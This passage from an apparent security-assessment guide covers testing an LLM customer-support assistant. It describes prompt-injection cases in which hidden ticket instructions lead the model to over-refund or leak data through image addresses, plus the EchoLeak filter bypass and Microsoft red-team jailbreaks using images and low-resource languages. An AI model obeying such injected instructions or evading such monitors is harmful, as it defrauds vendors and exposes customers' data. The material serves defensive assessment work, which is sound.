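Three assessors may report the refund problem separately. The architecture reviewer has three matrix cells with no firm control, the code reviewer has a function with no limit, and the joint tester has a log of the software paying $400 on a $40 order. These belong in one finding if one repair would stop them all. Adding a limit to the refund software would stop all three, so the missing limit becomes the root cause, and the log becomes evidence of what an attacker could gain.

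Defect 3 stays separate because the model would still follow hidden instructions after the vendor added the limit. An attacker could use those instructions to give a customer false information or put data in an image address. The report should link defect 3 to the refund and console findings, and rate each of those findings by the harm the whole attack can do. If the team rated the parts alone, it might consider the missing limit minor because customers can't call the refund software directly, and defect 3 minor because most attempts fail.

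Merging findings by symptom can hide a flaw. If the team files everything under "prompt injection", the vendor may install a filter and close the refund and console findings too. If the team instead splits findings by wording, an automated campaign can produce hundreds of critical findings that all need the same repair.

Sometimes the cause isn't clear. If the assistant shows a customer another company's order, the source could be the cache, an unfiltered search or an old summary in the wrong index. Before merging this finding with defect 1, the team should correct the cache key on the test copy and see whether the leak stops.

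### Choosing a repair that lasts

The vendor could respond to the excessive refund in three places, and any of the repairs might make the tester's original ticket fail.

| Repair | What it changes | How to check it | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmer system prompt or different model | How often the model requests the refund | New trials, with attacks adapted to the change | A model update, another prompt edit or a better attack |
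| Filter in front of the model | How many hostile tickets reach the model | New trials, plus honest tickets to count false alarms | New wording, another language or a new file type |
| Limit in the refund software | Whether the payment goes through | Hand-written tool calls, rerun after every code change | A mistake in later code or a new way to pay |

A prompt change takes minutes, so it makes sense as a stopgap while developers write and review the limit. But the vendor can't confirm that it works by resubmitting the four tickets that succeeded, because an attacker would write new ones. Even if 100 new tickets all failed, that wouldn't prove the change works, since a true success rate of 1.6% would produce the same result about 20% of the time. The vendor would also have to repeat the measurement for every new model. OWASP's 2026 list warns against using a system prompt as the only control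 on authorisation, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

The limit in the refund software needs only an ordinary regression test, an automated check that an old fault hasn't returned. Developers can save the tool calls from the joint tests and rerun them after each change, expecting the same results. OWASP recommends the same approach for retrieval permissions, because the test doesn't involve a model. The permissions test should check the tenant separately from the document, so that it fails if a search returns the right document to the wrong company.

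These tests protect only the routes they cover, so they would miss a new tool that issued unlimited store credit.

Code changes can't fully prevent false promises in the chat window, but the vendor can reduce what they might cost, for example by sending questions about compensation to a person. Similarly, OWASP's AIVSS recommends restricting an agent's capabilities when they account for most of a score, since patching the underlying flaw would do little.

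### When to test again

The vendor can decide in advance which tests to repeat after each kind of product change, since not every change requires a full reassessment.

| Change | Code and architecture review | Model-level testing |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Only the code that reads the model's tool calls | Repeat the campaign, including attacks that failed before |
| New system prompt | Only if it inserts new data or drops a rule that the code doesn't enforce | Repeat the campaign |
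| New tool | Add it to the matrix, review its code and send it hand-written calls | Run trials aimed at the new tool |
| New data source | Find out who can write to it, then review its parser and search permissions | Plant hostile documents in it |
| New permission | Repeat the access tests and rate the linked findings again | Run trials only for goals the permission makes possible |

A new model mainly requires retesting the model half, because the refund software behaves the same whichever model calls it. A new tool or data source requires retesting both halves. After a permission change, retesting starts with the code half, but the change can also make an old model finding much more serious, even if the attack succeeds no more often. If the vendor raised the refund limit from $50 to $5,000, the model might still follow 4% of hidden instructions, but the expected loss per hostile ticket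 could rise from $2 to $200.

Changes that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose one team lets the assistant read product reviews and another lets it send email. Neither team may notice that a stranger's review can now trigger an email to anyone. OWASP asks assessors to look for such interactions, so somebody should update the whole matrix after each change, including the cells the change wasn't meant to affect.

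The model may need retesting even if the vendor changes nothing. OWASP lists newly discovered attack techniques and scheduled reviews as triggers for retesting. A vendor that rents its model should also find out whether the provider can update it under the same name. If so, the vendor can request a version that won't change or run a small set of known attacks every week. A sudden change in the results would be a reason to repeat the full campaign, although steady results wouldn't rule out new attacks.

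### Reporting what nobody tested

The report should list untested areas as findings, as OWASP advises, because a reader who sees no mention of file attachments, for example, may assume they are safe. OWASP also asks testers to state how thoroughly they tested each part of the system and how many attacks they used on it.

A useful entry describes the untested area and what could go wrong there. For the assistant, the assessors might write that they had no access to the hosted retrieval index and couldn't check how it handles an empty company name. In the worst case, a search would cover every tenant's documents. The entry should also list the access needed to test this and the person at the vendor who has accepted the risk until then.

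Assessors can't list everything they didn't test, so they have to use the threat model to decide what belongs on the list. It should include every cell of the matrix without a result and every route for untrusted text that the team discovered too late to examine. The assessors can't measure the severity of these entries, but they can state the worst outcome that the design allows.

### Monitoring between tests

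Someone may find a working attack the day after a retest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that neither testing nor guardrails can make these applications immune, so their owners should treat attacks as a normal condition of running them. They want the applications monitored by tools and teams like those that already watch computers for signs of intrusion. Their position paper lists fourteen categories of threat and matches the attacks in each with data the owner should log.

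For retrieval, this data includes the source of each passage, its position in the search results and any recent changes to it. An alarm could then flag a document that keeps appearing in searches on unrelated subjects. It might well have flagged the EchoLeak email, which the researchers wrote to match as many topics as possible. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for hidden text by comparing a ticket's raw characters with a standardised version and counting the invisible ones.

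OWASP's new maturity model for companies that use agents similarly places occasional red teaming without continuous monitoring at the second-lowest of four levels, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework*. The highest level requires continuous oversight and a way to pause the agent.

Monitoring could protect the support assistant because most attacks on it fail. At a 4% success rate, an attacker needs 25 tickets on average for one success. If the vendor suspended the account after ten hostile tickets, the chance of at least one success would be about 34%, compared with 98% over 100 tickets. This assumes that the monitor recognises every failed attempt and that the attacker can't open another account.

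The first assumption is doubtful. Some of the proposed alarms look for commands in text that should contain only data, but honest customers also write commands, such as "cancel my order and refund my card". The alarms might go off so often that staff would learn to ignore them. A careful attacker could also avoid suspicious wording, as the EchoLeak researchers did. Even a correct alert may arrive after the refund has left the account.

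The logs also create a new risk because they contain customers' messages, so they need their own access controls. OWASP recommends testing whether an agent under attack can alter or suppress the logs.

Zhang and colleagues' scheme excludes attacks on training and flaws that come from ordinary software, so it can't replace code review. It does include cache keys that mix up users' data, which is the assistant's first defect. A monitor could catch this defect by checking whether each passage belongs to the customer's company. Software that can make this check can also withhold the passage, so the vendor should use it to block the leak as well as raise an alert.

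## What the evidence says about combining methods

A hybrid assessment costs more than a single test, so a buyer may ask for proof that combining methods finds flaws a single method would miss. Researchers have measured this on conventional software. For products that contain a language model, much of the evidence comes from case reports and lists of published flaws.

### Comparisons on conventional software

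In 2011, Andrew Austin and Laurie Williams compared four ways of finding security flaws in two medical-record systems, in a paper titled *One Technique is Not Enough*. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, added a third system. These were the four methods:

- In systematic manual testing, a person writes test cases in advance and then carries them out on the running product.
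- In exploratory manual testing, a person tries whatever experience suggests.
- In automated penetration testing, a tool sends hostile inputs to the running product without access to its code.
- In static analysis, a tool scans the source code for patterns that indicate flaws.

Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on a much larger product and also reported the earlier counts:

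| Method | OpenEMR | Tolven | PatientOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic manual testing | 63 | 36 | 37 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 8 or 12 (Elder and colleagues give both) | 0 | 1 |
| Automated penetration testing | 710 | 22 | Tool not applicable |
| Static analysis | 1,321 | 50 | 145 |

Austin and colleagues checked by hand whether different methods had found the same vulnerabilities, and found little overlap. Static analysis found the most implementation bugs, and systematic testing found the most design flaws. Metro (2020), in *An Empirical Case Study to Compare the Effectiveness and Efficiency*, illustrates the difference between bugs and design flaws with a file that the wrong person can open. This is an implementation bug if the code checks permissions incorrectly and a design flaw if the product never checks them. By this standard, the support assistant's cache has an implementation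 bug, and the assistant's missing refund limit is a design flaw.

Austin and colleagues recommended using at least systematic testing and static analysis. Static analysis took patience, because only about one in six of the tool's 9,140 alerts was correct.

Elder and colleagues tested OpenMRS, a medical-record system with almost four million lines of code, about eight times as many as the largest of the three systems tested earlier.

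| Method | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Found by no other method | Flaws per hour (student teams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Automated penetration testing | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |

Together the methods found 1,033 different flaws, and only 30 of these came up in more than one method. The only finding static analysis shared with the other three methods was that the product's error pages revealed details of the system. Static analysis found the most flaws, but exploratory testing found half of the 329 more severe ones. However, 62 students did the exploratory testing, far more people than worked on the other methods.

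Part of the separation between the methods' findings comes from how the researchers counted them. The static tools reported 233 functions that were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in. The automated penetration tests reported a similar weakness once, for the whole product. A team that merged findings by root cause might well have counted all 234 as one finding shared by two methods.

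How flaws are counted also affects which method looks fastest. In the OpenMRS study, the automated penetration tests produced 787 correct alerts, which pointed to 23 separate flaws. Elder and colleagues suspect that Austin's team counted alerts as flaws, which would help explain the 710 flaws reported in OpenEMR. Austin's team and Metro both ranked automated penetration testing as the fastest method per flaw. Elder and colleagues ranked it last, roughly level with systematic testing, even though they studied the same product as Metro.

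The rankings for speed are therefore unreliable, but in all of these studies the methods mostly found different flaws. This evidence is narrow, because every study covered medical-record software and Williams took part in or supervised all of them. Elder and colleagues estimate that a statistically significant comparison of effectiveness would need at least 10 to 20 more applications.

### How far the results apply to AI products

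These researchers tested software like the support assistant's login, refund software and staff console, so the results apply to those parts fairly directly. But the studies didn't include a language model, an architecture review or a person reading the code line by line. Elder and colleagues considered it infeasible to read all of OpenMRS by hand.

A human reviewer with a threat model can find flaws that a pattern-matching tool would probably miss, such as the assistant's cache defect. The reviewer might also find some of the access problems that exploratory testers discover from outside, so human code review may overlap with testing more than static analysis did. AI reviewers could increase the overlap further, because some now read the source code and then attack the running product.

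There is reason to expect less overlap between the findings of code review and red teaming when they assess the model itself. A reviewer could find a database injection flaw by reading the code, and a tester could find it by attacking the system from outside, but only trials can show how often the model follows hidden instructions.

It's also unclear how to count a model's failures. The 4 successes in 100 trials could be one finding, or four if each successful ticket counts separately. If they count separately, testers could increase the number of findings by running more trials. In the OpenMRS study, 97% of the flaws were each found by only one method. Calculating a comparable percentage for the assistant would require an arbitrary decision about what counts as one flaw.

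### Microsoft's 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team up to October 2024. By then, the team had carried out more than 80 operations since 2021 on more than 100 products, including both models and applications built on them. The team focused mainly on conventional application security in 2021 and later spent more of its time on harmful content.

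Four of the paper's five case studies concern what a model generates. In one, the team wrote forbidden requests on an image, and the model often complied, though it usually refused the same requests as text. In another, the team connected a model to speech software to see whether it could run a scam by voice.

The vulnerability in the remaining case came from outdated software, not from a model's behaviour. A video-processing application used an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling audio and video. This left it open to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly. The testers scanned the application's services, built a malicious video playlist file, and uploaded it. They then checked the application's responses for details of internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated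 environment with no network access.

Testers who only wrote prompts would have had no reason to upload such a file. A code reviewer could have found the problem by comparing the FFmpeg version with published security advisories. The four methods in the OpenMRS study might also have missed the problem. Elder and colleagues left out tools that check third-party components, and none of their methods found a flaw in the category for outdated components.

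Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite an attack by other researchers on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Someone who intercepted the encrypted replies could accurately reconstruct them from the lengths of the tokens. The flaw was in how the service sent its data rather than in the model, and the only remedy was to change the service.

Another of the team's operations needed both kinds of skill. The testers used prompt injections in a language for which models have little training data to identify the application's internal Python functions. They then used an indirect injection to produce a script that called those functions, and ran it to extract private user data. A tester with the source code could have skipped the first step, but would still have needed a prompt that produced the script.

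These cases show that testing only the model can miss a serious flaw, but not how often this happens. Microsoft's team chose which cases to publish, and the paper doesn't break down its findings by cause or by method. The record also ends two years ago, before many of today's agents existed.

### Lists of published flaws

Published advisories give a rough idea of how often flaws originate outside the model. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* classified GitHub advisories and found supply-chain risks more than twice as often as prompt injection. A company that tested only its model would miss many known problems.

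Security advisories suit flaws that have a version number and a patch. A developer can announce that version 2.3 of a package fixes a hole, but has no obvious equivalent for a model that follows 4% of hidden instructions. Advisory lists therefore probably understate how common such failures are. Surveys of research are also poor evidence of what goes wrong in practice, because they show what researchers choose to study. Moia and colleagues, for example, reviewed 198 works on attacks and defences.

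A perfect list of causes wouldn't show whether to combine methods, because assessors can sometimes find the same flaw in several ways. In a direct test, separate teams would assess the same AI product for the same number of hours. One team would only write prompts, another would only review code and design, and a third would divide its time between the two. The organisers would plant some flaws so they could count those the teams missed. Neither the medical-record studies nor Microsoft's paper includes a test like this.

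Combining methods may also reduce false alarms. AgentFuzz, which confirms each dangerous path in the code with a working prompt, raised none in its tests, while LLMSmith raised hundreds. Both tools start from the code, though, so the comparison doesn't show what a team of prompt writers working alone would have found.

### Estimating the flaws that remain

If two methods find mostly different flaws, there could be many more that neither found. Some assessors try to estimate how many with capture-recapture, a technique ecologists use to count animals. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. Few marked fish suggest a large population.

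Suppose a code review of some product finds 12 flaws, red teaming finds 8, and 2 of these are the same. Together they have found 18. Red teaming found 2 of the reviewer's 12 flaws, or one in six. If it finds one in six of all flaws, its own 8 imply a total of 48. In general, the estimate is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

where *a* and *b* are the numbers that the two methods found and *m* is the number they share. With 48 flaws in total, 30 would still be undiscovered.

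The calculation assumes that a flaw found by one method is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. This is unlikely for code review and red teaming. Suppose the product really has 18 flaws in its code and 10 in the model's behaviour:

| | Code flaws | Behaviour flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Found by code review | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Found by red teaming | 3 | 5 | 8 |
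| Found by both | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 48, but the product has only 28 flaws, 10 of which are still unfound. For the code flaws alone, the formula gives 12 × 3 / 2 = 18, which is correct. It can't estimate the number of behaviour flaws, because only one method can find them.

The formula can be far wrong, as it was for OpenMRS. The three methods that tested the running product found 211 different flaws in total, static analysis found 823, and only one flaw appeared in both sets. From these counts, the formula gives an estimate of 173,653 flaws. Merging the 234 findings about request forgery into one shared flaw would have lowered the estimate to about 62,000.

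Small numbers make the estimate unstable even when the assumption is reasonable. In the example with 12 and 8 flaws, an overlap of 1 would double the estimate to 96, and an overlap of 3 would reduce it to 32. Assessors can change the overlap by one just by deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw.

An estimate can also be too low. For example, a product might have 10 obvious flaws and 40 subtle ones. The reviewer finds all the obvious flaws and 2 subtle ones, and the red team finds 8 of the obvious ones. The overlap is 8, so the estimated total is 12, and the assessors conclude that they have found everything even though 38 subtle flaws remain.

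The degree of overlap therefore doesn't prove whether a product is clean or has many flaws. Planting known flaws in a test copy gives more direct evidence, at least for flaws like the planted ones. Mozilla's wiki has informal notes on a study of static-analysis tools from around 2011. The notes group the flaws in the study's test cases by how many tools found them, and the largest groups are the flaws found by no tool and those found by exactly one. Assessors can also closely examine a random sample of what a method cleared, as the AgentFuzz team did.

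Software can still have flaws after being examined with several methods. Austin and Williams examined OpenEMR with four methods in 2011, and the security company AISLE has since reported finding 38 new flaws in it. The report is a vendor's claim about its own security product, and OpenEMR has had many years of changes since 2011, so some of the flaws may be recent.

### Cost and duplicated work

Combining methods is expensive mainly because it takes skilled people. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), by three researchers at the technology company Infosys, describes manual red teaming as too slow and costly to repeat often. The researchers also warn that an attack success rate may not be reproducible between sessions, so a team may have to pay for several runs to get a usable figure. They favour automation, which makes the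 runs cheaper but leaves people with more results to check.

Exploratory testing found the most flaws per hour in the OpenMRS study, but that may not justify putting every hour of a fixed budget into it. The rates come from student assignments that covered only part of the product, and at least three of the student teams expected them to change over a longer period. One team predicted that new manual test cases would become harder to think of. If they were right, the first day of a new method could be more useful than the tenth day of a familiar one, although the study didn't measure this.

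The same study gives some support for leaving a method out. Without automated penetration testing, the researchers would have missed 13 of the 1,033 flaws. Without systematic testing, they would have missed 11. They recommend using as many methods as resources allow only if the goal is to find "all" the flaws. Otherwise, they recommend choosing methods according to the project's goals. Their results support pairing two very different methods more strongly than using every available method.

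Duplicates were rare in the OpenMRS study, and sorting alerts wasted more effort. One automated tool raised 2,862 alerts, of which 2,597 were false, nearly all from a single rule. Elder and colleagues suggest adjusting or removing rules that don't fit the product. The assessors of the support assistant could save more time by sharing one threat model and one test copy.

Some duplication is useful. When the code reviewer finds the missing refund limit and the joint tester gets the software to pay $400 on a $40 order, they have found the same flaw, but the payment also proves that no check elsewhere blocks it. That may persuade a developer who doubts the code reviewer's finding.

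Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that red teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater". Adding code review doesn't remove this danger, because a report that lists three kinds of testing may reassure a customer more than a report that lists one, even if nobody examined the code that handles payments.

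### Spending the money on redesign

The vendor might do more good by spending some of the money on changing the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that one must assume a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output. If the vendor accepts that, paying testers to confirm it seems wasteful. A developer could add a refund limit in less time than it takes to plan a hundred attack trials.

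This argument is right about the refund limit. Running trials to measure how easily the model can break a limit is of little use when the code will soon enforce that limit.

But the vendor still needs some assessment to know what to redesign. The refund limit is an easy choice because everyone knows the assistant pays refunds, but fewer people would think of the images on the staff console. Of the parts of a hybrid assessment, architecture review supports redesign most directly, and it doesn't require an attack campaign.

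The new design also needs testing, because developers can make mistakes in security controls. EchoLeak bypassed both a link filter and a browser rule that were meant to stop data from leaving. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that fixes can introduce new risks, and suggest that repeated rounds of attack and repair may work better than a single round of red teaming.

Some harms, such as false promises in the chat window, will remain after any affordable redesign, so the vendor will still need trials to measure how often they happen.

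Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of practical security as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, which suggests when to stop testing. If the vendor caps each refund at $50 and 4% of hostile tickets succeed, an attacker earns $2 per ticket on average. Once opening an account and inventing a plausible order costs more than that, further refund trials have little value. This reasoning is riskier for customer data, since one successful leak could be worth a great deal to an attacker.

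No study has established the best way to divide a small budget for a product like this, so the vendor has to use judgement. With five days for the support assistant, one reasonable plan would be to spend the first day on the architecture matrix, the next two on the retrieval, refund and console code, and the fourth on hand-written tool calls, searches from two companies' accounts and stand-in replies. The fifth day would go to attacks on the model, aimed at whatever the code can't prevent.
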